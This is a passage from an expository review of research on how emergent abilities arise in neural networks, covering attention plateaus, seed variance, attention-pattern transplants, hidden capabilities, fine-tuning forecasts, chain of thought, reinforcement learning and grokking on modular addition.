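*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains the delay with a model simple enough to analyse with equations. The input is a sequence of T vectors with d numbers each, and the correct output depends only on the last vector. The network has to learn both to attend to that vector and to map it to the correct output. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets a weight of only 1/T and the output weights receive a very weak learning signal. While those weights are near zero, shifting attention to the last vector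 does little to reduce the error. As the attention and the output weights improve, each strengthens the learning signal for the other.

Let w be the progress of the output weights, and Δ the amount by which the attention score of the useful vector exceeds the others. While attention to that vector is still low, the published equations simplify to

dw/dt ≈ e^Δ / (T√d)

dΔ/dt ≈ w e^Δ / (T√d)

Dividing one by the other gives Δ = w²/2. The attention on the useful vector is e^Δ/(e^Δ + T − 1), so for 512 vectors with 64 numbers each, learning goes roughly like this:

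| Share of the plateau that has passed | Output weights (target: 8) | Attention on the useful vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 68% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 2 | 1.4% |
| 99.7% | 3 | 15% |

The change in this model is sudden because two parts reinforce each other, not because something accumulates to a critical amount. In simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d, so doubling the sequence length T about doubled the plateau. The delay grew faster in a more realistic task that requires an induction head, where doubling the number of items the network had to search made learning take almost five times as long. Repeating the relevant item within the prompt made learning up to four times faster.

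In these equations, the output weights are an obstacle as well as attention, because they have to start learning first. Starting with the right attention would cut the time for the example in the table from about 5,000 units to about 64. Starting with the right output weights instead would cut it to about 500.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested this by training a small transformer to read 16 numbers and write the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly, but the share of attention on the relevant numbers rose gradually, starting well before the drop.

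They then froze the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) from a trained network and retrained the remaining layers from a random start. The plateau disappeared, but it remained when they froze only the trained embeddings or only the trained feedforward block. The network had no softmax, the step that converts scores into weights through an exponential, so the exponential in the table above can't be the only cause of sudden learning.

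Their other tasks included adding numbers of up to four digits, with the answer written units digit first. During the plateau, the network got only one digit right, the final 0 or 1 that records whether the top column produced a carry. In the trained network, each digit of the answer drew on the matching digits of the two numbers and, to a lesser extent, on the previous column's digits, which determine the carry.

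### The same size, different luck

If a network has to find a pattern by trial and error, some runs should find it sooner than others. A run's seed is the random number that fixes its starting weights and, in some studies, the order of its data. Most published scaling curves, including those for GPT-3, show one run per model size, so we can't tell from them how much the results depend on the seed.

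Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with 200 seeds at each model size. Training problems had up to 35 digits, and test problems had 40. The models wrote the answer backwards and had markers to help them match up the digits. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, with some runs failing nearly all the 40-digit sums and others solving most of them. A second task, counting from one number to another, produced similar results with 250 seeds per size.

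Two clusters are enough to produce a jump in a graph even if nothing jumps in the underlying odds. Suppose that failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success rises evenly over five sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | One series of runs | Another series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 90% |
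| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

In this example, 57% of series with one run per size show a single clean jump, though not always at the same size. Another 41% go up and down. About 1% succeed at every size, or about two of 200 seeds. In the real experiment, the scores of successful runs also improved with size, so a series that stayed in the upper cluster looked smooth. Using the same seed number for every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces for one size have no meaningful relation to those for another.

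Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. For each sum they took the highest loss on any digit, which changes continuously, and the runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring alone can't explain the split.

The researchers did find a real threshold in size. Very successful runs first appeared at three layers when they varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. Most runs succeeded only in larger models. The size at which a typical run succeeds can be well above the minimum size for the task, and a graph with one run per size cannot distinguish the two.

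On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models became wider, while the accuracy of the successful runs kept rising. The average dipped because runs became less likely to succeed. Some of the U-shaped curves that Wu and Lo found on benchmarks could have a similar cause, although they attributed the curves to the difference between easy and hard questions.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model, and retrained the whole model on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 restarts of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected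 from guessing. Every restart of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored at least about 25%. Most of this variation concerns the answer format, since the models had acquired their knowledge before the reset.

A grammar experiment comes closer to showing how models learn a rule. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move "does", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. The questions in the training data also fitted a simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb. Models with three layers averaged around 70% on sentences that separate the two rules. Increasing the depth to six layers made the models more systematic, but they did not all learn the same rule. Most of the 80 six-layer runs scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

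Luck has limits as an explanation. Du and colleagues' three models differed in size, but their exam results fell on one curve when plotted against loss. If luck had dominated, the curves should have diverged. But averaging over thousands of questions may hide a good deal of luck on individual ones. The general training loss hides it too, and formed a single smooth cluster across the Qwen restarts.

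### Transplanting attention patterns

Zhao and colleagues compared the scores of finished runs and didn't look for the internal change that makes a run succeed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University looked for that change in pretrained language models by comparing the same run just before and just after it first succeeded. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, ten seeds per size and 154 saved checkpoints per run.

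They tested four tasks, each with one prompt:

- *Repetition*: the prompt contains a string of tokens and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply.
- *In-context repetition*: after "atten" and "tion" have appeared together in the prompt, the model has to complete a second "atten".
- *Pattern completion*: the model has to continue a numbered list, a skill that Michaud and colleagues had also identified in Pythia.
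- *Indirect object identification*: in a sentence about John and Mary, the model has to work out that John gives something to Mary and not to himself.

A capability counted as present when the correct token was the model's most likely next token. On the repetition task, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size succeeded at very different training steps, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the correct token typically stayed low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

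To find out what had changed, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another. They took the first checkpoint that solved the prompt and the one before it. One head at a time, they inserted the later checkpoint's attention pattern into the earlier checkpoint, changing nothing else. Then they ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token, and inserted the patterns of up to 16 top heads together.

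That closed the gap between the two checkpoints without any further training. More heads gave a larger improvement. On the repetition task, one of the important heads had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy, as in Olsson and colleagues' two-step mechanism. For the sentence about John and Mary, a head that had attended mainly to "John" now attended mainly to "Mary".

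It is less certain that the change is sudden than that the heads play a causal role. Most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is nearly as long as the whole window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Token probability can also exaggerate a change, even though it is a continuous score. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 7 to 1, its probability stays below 2% for the first half of the fall and then climbs to 37%. Plotting loss instead of probability would show how much of the jump remains.

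A bigger problem is that the study used only one prompt for each task. The researchers chose this design because different prompts for the same task began to work at different times. But a capability has to hold for new inputs too. If each prompt starts working suddenly but at a different time, the share of prompts that a model can handle may rise gradually.

Baherwani and colleagues partly address this by comparing the top 16 heads for different prompts of the repetition task. In seven of the largest models, two prompts shared 6 of their 16 heads on average (range 2 to 10). This is well above what would be expected by chance, so the prompts use some of the same components. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that one circuit does the copying and others determine when to use it, and that a model may learn these at different times.

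### When the pattern is known in advance

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built tasks that do. In the linear-map task, the input is a row of 16 random bits. Each of the 16 output bits says whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even:

output = A × input, modulo 2

The matrix A is a fixed table of zeros and ones, and the three ones in each row mark where the network has to look. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the rows one after another, each with a sudden drop in loss. During one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads went from attending almost evenly to attending to the right positions for one output bit. The order in which the rows were learned varied with the random seed.

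The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores at the positions marked in A. The network learned the task almost immediately, with a smooth loss curve. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per row, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

Tables with about half the positions marked were the hardest to learn, which fits the idea of a search. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. When the input had 32 bits, the network almost always failed unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

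The task is an extreme case, however, because a network that knows only two of the three bits can do no better than chance at predicting whether the sum of all three is odd or even. In ordinary language, attending to some of the relevant words usually helps a little, so the search should be easier.

MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with a learned way of mixing positions that is the same for every input, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer. Since both architectures had the same data, the transformer's long plateau on this task must come from how it learns which positions to attend to. MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on a second artificial task, where the network had to apply the same local rule at every position.

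### Testing the conceptual-threshold hypothesis

The hypothesis claims that the pieces of a structure bring little benefit until a critical amount is in place (premise 3), and that performance jumps at that point (premise 4). The attention experiments support something like premise 3. In Gopalani and Hu's network, attention to the right numbers was already improving while the loss barely moved. However, the pieces in that network are parts of an attention pattern rather than concepts.

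Premise 4 holds up less well. If a transplanted attention pattern brings out a capability at once, then the earlier model already had everything else the capability needs. In that case, the model had the concepts before it could perform the task, so reaching a critical amount of concepts can't have triggered the jump. The linear-map result is weaker evidence on this point because the network still had to learn the remaining steps after it received the pattern. It shows only that those steps are quick to learn.

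One could save premise 4 by counting "look for what followed this token last time" as the last relation between concepts that the model was missing, but this would make the premise almost empty. Every account agrees that a model succeeds once nothing is missing.

The transplants also go back only one checkpoint, so the other parts may have been ready for a long time or for only a few hundred steps. In the second case, the jump came almost when the hypothesis predicts. Repeating the transplant in progressively older checkpoints would show how far back it still works. The longer the gap between that point and the natural jump, the stronger the evidence against premise 4.

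For copying tasks, the attention pattern contains most of the solution, because once a head attends to the right token, the model only has to reproduce it. With "48 plus 76", the model must still work out that 8 and 6 make 14 after a head attends to those digits. The transplants are therefore weak evidence about whether an earlier checkpoint had the concepts for a harder task.

The differences between seeds are a separate problem for the hypothesis. In the percolation model, the links come from the data, and a class reaches its threshold after about 400 of them. The number of links would vary randomly by about 20, or 5%, from run to run, so the runs should cross the threshold at similar times. The smaller Pythia models vary far more than that, and some never learn the repetition task. Defenders would have to argue that the starting weights strongly affect how quickly a model forms concepts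 from its training data.

Baherwani and colleagues also report a preliminary test using data with no real-world concepts. Before ordinary training, they trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences, either nested brackets or the output of simple grid-based rules. In-context repetition then tended to appear earlier, even counting the extra training. We would expect this if practice at finding patterns matters more than knowledge. But pattern completion did not consistently benefit, and the test used only four seeds.

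The two accounts might also apply to different stages of the same process. In Lubana and colleagues' artificial language, the rise came much later than their formula predicts, possibly because the network was still learning the right attention pattern. Supplying that pattern would test this. If the rise then moved close to the predicted point, percolation would explain when the knowledge is sufficient, and attention would explain the delay.

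### From small models to large ones

The Pythia models in the transplant study all have fewer than half a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. The researchers leave open whether the result extends to larger models and more advanced capabilities. They also caution that the right attention pattern in their artificial tasks depends on position, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content.

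The account suggests why size should matter. In the artificial tasks, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads give more chances of success. Adding layers helped less reliably because it made the linear map harder to learn.

Zucchet and colleagues point out that their theory concerns when a single network learns something during training, while the famous 2022 curves plot finished models against total computation, which combines model size with length of training. None of these experiments connects the two. A capability could appear on such a curve because the larger model had more time to find a pattern, because it had the capacity to use one, or both. Simpler networks without attention can also learn abruptly, so a sudden rise in a large model does not by itself show that an attention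 pattern caused it.

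## Abilities that are present before they show

A model that fails a test may lack the capability, or the prompt may not have brought it out. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. Someone who speaks two languages may use only one all day, and an observer would not learn that they speak the other. Transplanting attention patterns from a later checkpoint already suggested such a gap in language models, but the transplant supplied a part the model was missing. The evidence for a hidden capability would be stronger if a small change to the model's own internal values were enough to bring it out.

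### The missing small blue circle

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found such a case in diffusion models that generate images. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then asked the models for small blue circles.

They plotted each model's progress in a "concept space", a graph with one axis for each concept. For the small blue circle, one axis gives the share of images with the right colour and the other the share with the right size. During training, the model traces a path that should end in the corner where both shares are 100%.

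How fast a model moves along an axis depends on the concept signal, the sensitivity of the data to that concept:

σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

Here z lists the values of the concepts, and G is the process that turns them into an image. A strong colour signal means that many pixels change a lot when the colour changes. The researchers could strengthen it by making red and blue more different, and the size signal by making the small circles smaller relative to the large ones. In both cases, models learned the concept in fewer steps.

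When the signals are unequal, the path is indirect. For example, if size has the stronger signal, a model asked for a small blue circle first moves towards producing small red ones, which it has seen in training. Then the path turns sharply towards small blue circles. This turn isn't visible in the ordinary loss and accuracy curves.

Park and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to vary colour and size separately at the turn, although most of their images were still wrong. They tested checkpoints from five runs in two ways. In one, they added or subtracted the component of the internal values that corresponds to a concept, such as "blue". In the other, they exaggerated the colour in the input, for example from 40% red, 40% green and 60% blue to 30%, 30% and 70%. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000. Ordinary prompting worked from about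 step 8,000 in some runs and failed in the others. Neither intervention worked before the turn, so the interventions can't have supplied the ability by themselves.

The researchers also replaced the input-processing module in earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training. In runs where ordinary prompting eventually worked, this brought out the ability at about the same point in training as the interventions did. So between steps 6,000 and 8,000, the model seems to have been learning mainly how to connect the input to a representation it already had.

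A less dramatic reading of the same results is that the ability was present but faint at step 6,000, and that part of the gap comes from the all-or-nothing way of counting colours. A model that responds weakly to "blue" might draw purplish circles, which would count as failures, and exaggerating the input would make them blue enough to count as successes. In a variant of the experiment, where the researchers hid the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles, requests for blue triangles did produce purple ones.

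The gap was larger with photographs of celebrities. A model that had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat" never did so in response to ordinary prompts, even after 2 million training steps, but researchers could produce the combination by intervening inside the model from about step 500,000. Park and colleagues propose that generative models in general have hidden capabilities of this kind, but acknowledge that their main evidence comes from simple artificial data.

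### Separate thresholds for acquiring and displaying

According to premise 4 of the conceptual-threshold hypothesis, performance jumps when the structure reaches its critical amount. If the small blue circle is typical, there are two thresholds, one for acquiring a capability and one for displaying it. Acquisition fits the hypothesis fairly well, because it was sudden and came at nearly the same step in every run. The display came a third later, or not at all, and benchmark curves measure only the display.

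The seed also affected whether ordinary prompting worked, but it hardly affected when the interventions began to work. The large differences between seeds in small Pythia models count against the hypothesis if they reflect when a model acquires a capability, but less so if they mostly reflect when the capability shows. Nobody has yet separated these two effects in those models.

Splitting the threshold also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Whenever a jump comes later than predicted, a defender can say that the capability was there but hidden. This can be tested only if someone can name an intervention that elicits the capability at the predicted time and fails before it, as Park and colleagues did for their circles. Their experiment had only two concepts, so it offers no evidence that a critical number of concepts causes the turn.

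Researchers have mostly studied coarser ways of bringing out an ability in a language model: improving the prompt, training the model further, or letting it write down intermediate steps. Each could explain some of the jumps in the curves that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022.

### Examples in the prompt and instruction tuning

Large models may have become better at using prompts rather than gaining many separate abilities. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the idea, larger models are predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) makes them better at doing what a prompt asks.

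Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these influences by testing models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on 20 of the tasks. The other two tested knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and grammar with nonsense words, which depends on formal knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the supposedly emergent abilities, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

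Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made these findings outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.4% of the school word problems in GSM8K, and OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 87.7% of a set of doctoral-level science questions. These scores make it hard to argue that language models can't reason at all. They are weaker evidence about what caused the jumps of 2022, because the newer models differ from GPT-3 in both size and training.

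The largest GPT-3 model solved most two-digit additions with no example in the prompt, so examples can't have been essential for that task. But a single example made the 13-billion-parameter model far more accurate, so that model already had much of the ability to add and didn't fully show it without an example. The 6.7-billion-parameter model gained much less. Better prompting therefore lets accuracy rise at a smaller model size, but the rise with size remains.

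In-context learning also needs explaining, and induction heads explain only part of it. An example in the prompt can show a model that the task is addition, but a single solved sum can hardly teach it to carry. If in-context learning accounts for the many puzzling jumps in ability by drawing on what the model already knew, we still have to explain how the model acquired that knowledge, which was the original question.

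### Moving the jump by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out more ability than a prompt can because it changes the weights. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuning raises weaker models' performance above chance, and used this effect to predict when stronger models would perform above chance without fine-tuning.

They worked with saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, a set of common-sense questions called CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Like Du and colleagues, they plotted performance against pretraining loss L and described it as flat up to a bend at loss E and rising in a straight line after that:

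performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance level and A is the slope. With more fine-tuning examples D, the bend moved to a higher loss, which means to weaker models. The relation was approximately

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to be fitted. To predict the bend for a model that has only a prompt, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt. With the invented values k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, the bend would be at a loss of 2.13 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at 2.01 after 500, and at 1.78 for a prompt with five.

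Snell and colleagues fitted the constants to the 3-billion-parameter model alone, which was still near chance on all four tests when prompted. The larger models then showed where the bend really was. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. By leaving out later checkpoints, the researchers also measured how far ahead the method could see:

| Test | Training computation at the rise, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
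|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This partly answers the objection that nobody can predict emergent abilities from smaller models, but the predictions reach only a short way ahead. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in computation, for tasks on which models had already begun to improve. The tolerance of 0.1 nats also covers a wide range of model sizes. In a genuine forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test, Snell and colleagues expected the LLaMA 2 series to begin succeeding 0.15 nats beyond its 70-billion-parameter model, which they translate into about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats means more than a doubling in size. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta didn't release a LLaMA 2 model that large.

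The researchers say they don't know whether fine-tuning surfaces an ability that is already there or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have brought about later. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, some of the shift may come from practice with the format. But fine-tuning could not move the bend indefinitely, since the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance even with all the available examples. They evidently lacked something the examples could not supply. A conceptual threshold would predict this, but missing skills or attention patterns would have the same effect.

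A small experiment by Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, suggests a mixture of surfacing and new learning. They trained tiny language models on Wikipedia articles and then had them answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. To find out how much the models already knew, they froze the transformer layers and trained only the token embeddings and a simple output layer. They compared the score with those of a fully fine-tuned model and an untrained network with the same trainable parts:

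share present before fine-tuning = (frozen − untrained) / (fully fine-tuned − untrained)

The share was 0.60 for the smallest model, with 0.4 million transformer parameters, and 0.47 for the largest, with 57 million (from scores of 44.7, 26.1 and 65.8). The frozen layers held somewhat more information in the larger models, but fine-tuning added even more. In this case, about half of the improvement came from information already in the frozen layers. The figure is approximate because retraining the embeddings also lets the model adapt to the task.

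### Written steps as extra computation

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, also leaves the weights unchanged. But it does more than a clearer question can, because the model performs extra computation for every token it writes.

Take 4,567 + 5,438. The school method starts on the right:

1. 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
2. 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
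3. 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
4. 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 10.

The answer is 10,005. If the last digit of the second number were 2 instead of 8, it would be 9,999. A model that answers directly from left to right therefore needs the result of the last column before it can write its first digit. Using the school method, it would have to work out four successive carries inside its layers. For a 40-digit number it would have to work out 40, with the same number of layers. A model that writes out the steps runs all its layers again for each column, and it can read the previous carry from its own text. Writing the answer backwards, as the small transformers of Zhao and colleagues did, has a similar effect.

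*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are problems that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. With T written steps, the transformer can carry out any computation that a circuit of T gates can perform, if its internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly speaking, each token can record the result of one gate for later tokens to use. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the transformer still can't solve problems outside AC⁰.

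The theorem still allows a model to answer addition problems directly, because addition has a shortcut. All the columns can be added at the same time, which gives 9, 9, 9 and 15 in the example. A column then receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9. This takes only a few stages for numbers of any length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) lists the addition of two numbers, the addition of many numbers and multiplication among the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, though the circuits may need gates that detect a majority, which AC⁰ doesn't allow. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can add any quantity of numbers correctly if its precision grows slowly with the input. A model that has learned the shortcut therefore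 doesn't need the written steps that the school method requires.

Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut. One is tracking five cups through a long series of rearrangements, each acting on the result of the one before. Li and colleagues trained transformers on a task of this kind and on two others that complexity theorists believe are inherently serial. Transformers that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed a very large number or failed altogether.

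Whether this matters for ordinary test questions is less clear. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models. In four of the tests, a limit of 32 or 64 tokens kept the models from working out the direct answers in writing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first direct and then with written steps:

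| Model | Word problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Exam questions (MMLU) | School science (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23.1 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 90.5 → 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.8 → 73.6 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.2 → 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 39.9 → 93.8 | 31.9 → 87.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

Written steps helped a great deal where one result feeds into the next, but very little where a question mainly tests knowledge. Direct answers also got worse as problems needed more successive steps, while answers with written reasoning hardly did. But Kurtulush points out that the mathematical limit that motivated the study applies only to prompts far longer than could physically exist. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps and the smallest of these models has 28 layers, so the models need not run out of layers. They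 may never have learned to chain calculations internally because they mostly saw written solutions.

In testing the conceptual-threshold hypothesis, we can infer little about a model's concepts from a flat curve of direct-answer accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 4.7% on competition mathematics when it answers directly, but 63.3% with the same weights when it can write out its steps. A model might know every single-digit sum and the rule for carrying and still fail at long additions because answering directly doesn't allow enough successive steps.

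### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to use such written steps well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The method greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it creates the ability to reason or makes existing abilities more reliable.

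Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training by a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves one of them 80% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 40%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from 99% to 50%.

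The real results followed this pattern. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. On a mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, so further training could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

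*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure because a model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once in hundreds of attempts. When the researchers gave credit only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained models did better at every k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. They found valid reasoning for 24, and made similar checks on a handful of competition problems. The sample is small, but Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

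*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper, defends the view that reinforcement learning builds new abilities. It argues that training perfects simple steps the model can already do, which then combine into long solutions the base model never produced. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and each succeeds half the time. The probabilities multiply, so the whole solution succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole succeeds in 12% of attempts. In a comparison at 256 attempts, the ability would look new, although the base model could already do every step.

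Both camps largely agree that the standard method has nothing to reinforce if all of the model's attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that training needs some outside structure to get past this point, and proposes a curriculum. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time and left open whether much more training would let the trained models overtake their base models.

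Other evidence favours the view that later training brings out abilities a model already has. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during this training, cites findings by Morris and colleagues that reinforcement learning may mostly activate or rearrange latent capabilities and add little new knowledge. New attention heads are compatible with these findings, because rearranging existing capabilities can involve new internal mechanisms.

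Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If a model must succeed reliably, a base model that finds the solution once in 100 attempts doesn't have the ability, and reinforcement learning creates it. If a single success is enough, whether the model has the ability depends on how many attempts researchers allow, since even random text would eventually contain a correct proof. Park and colleagues' interventions meet the stricter standard because they produced the right image almost every time. No one has shown that a comparable intervention can make a base language model solve hard mathematics problems as reliably as reinforcement learning does.

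## How models do arithmetic

Test scores alone can't show whether a model that often adds correctly has learned to add. Premise 1 of the conceptual-threshold hypothesis is that a capability rests on general structure, not on separately memorised cases. Addition is a good test of this premise because researchers have traced much of the computation inside several models. They understand it best in a small network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

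### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock the fixed number is 12, so 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. The sum can also be done by rotating the hour hand. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is three o'clock.

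In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method in a transformer they had trained to add on a dial with 113 positions. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feedforward block, which processes each position in the input separately. The 113 numbers started out as arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the training data mentioned angles.

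A network has no hand to turn, but it can multiply and add. It stores a number a as the two coordinates of a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step. School trigonometry then gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 7 and 8 on the twelve-hour dial, the first line gives (−0.87)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.87) = 0, and the second gives (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90°.

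To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On the twelve-hour dial, 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87. On a dial with 113 positions, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore uses five dials at once, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions out of 113. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the numbers next to it score about −2.

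The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five dials raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the dials lowered it by 70%. The proposed mechanism therefore works better alone than the whole network does, a test that few explanations of a neural network have passed. The researchers could also describe 433 of the 512 neurons well, each with the waves of a single dial.

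### A circuit that forms out of sight

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, so they could search for it earlier in training. They used two progress measures. The first is the network's loss when it can use only the five dials. The second is its loss on the training pairs when it can't use them, which shows how much it still relies on memorization.

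| Passes through the data | Loss with only the dials | Training loss without the dials | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network memorises. In the second, it gradually relies less on memory and more on the circuit, although its results on the training and test pairs hardly change. In the third, training removes the memorised answers because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is smaller for a compact circuit than for a store of separate answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network never grokked.

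These results fit premises 2 and 3 of the hypothesis, since the network builds the structure gradually, with no visible benefit for thousands of passes. They fit premise 4 less well, because the circuit had largely formed before the jump, and accuracy rose when the network lost its memorised answers. Someone could reply that the circuit was still improving then, because the loss measured using only the dials was still falling. But the measures can't predict a jump, because calculating them requires knowing the finished circuit, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory of when the transition will come.

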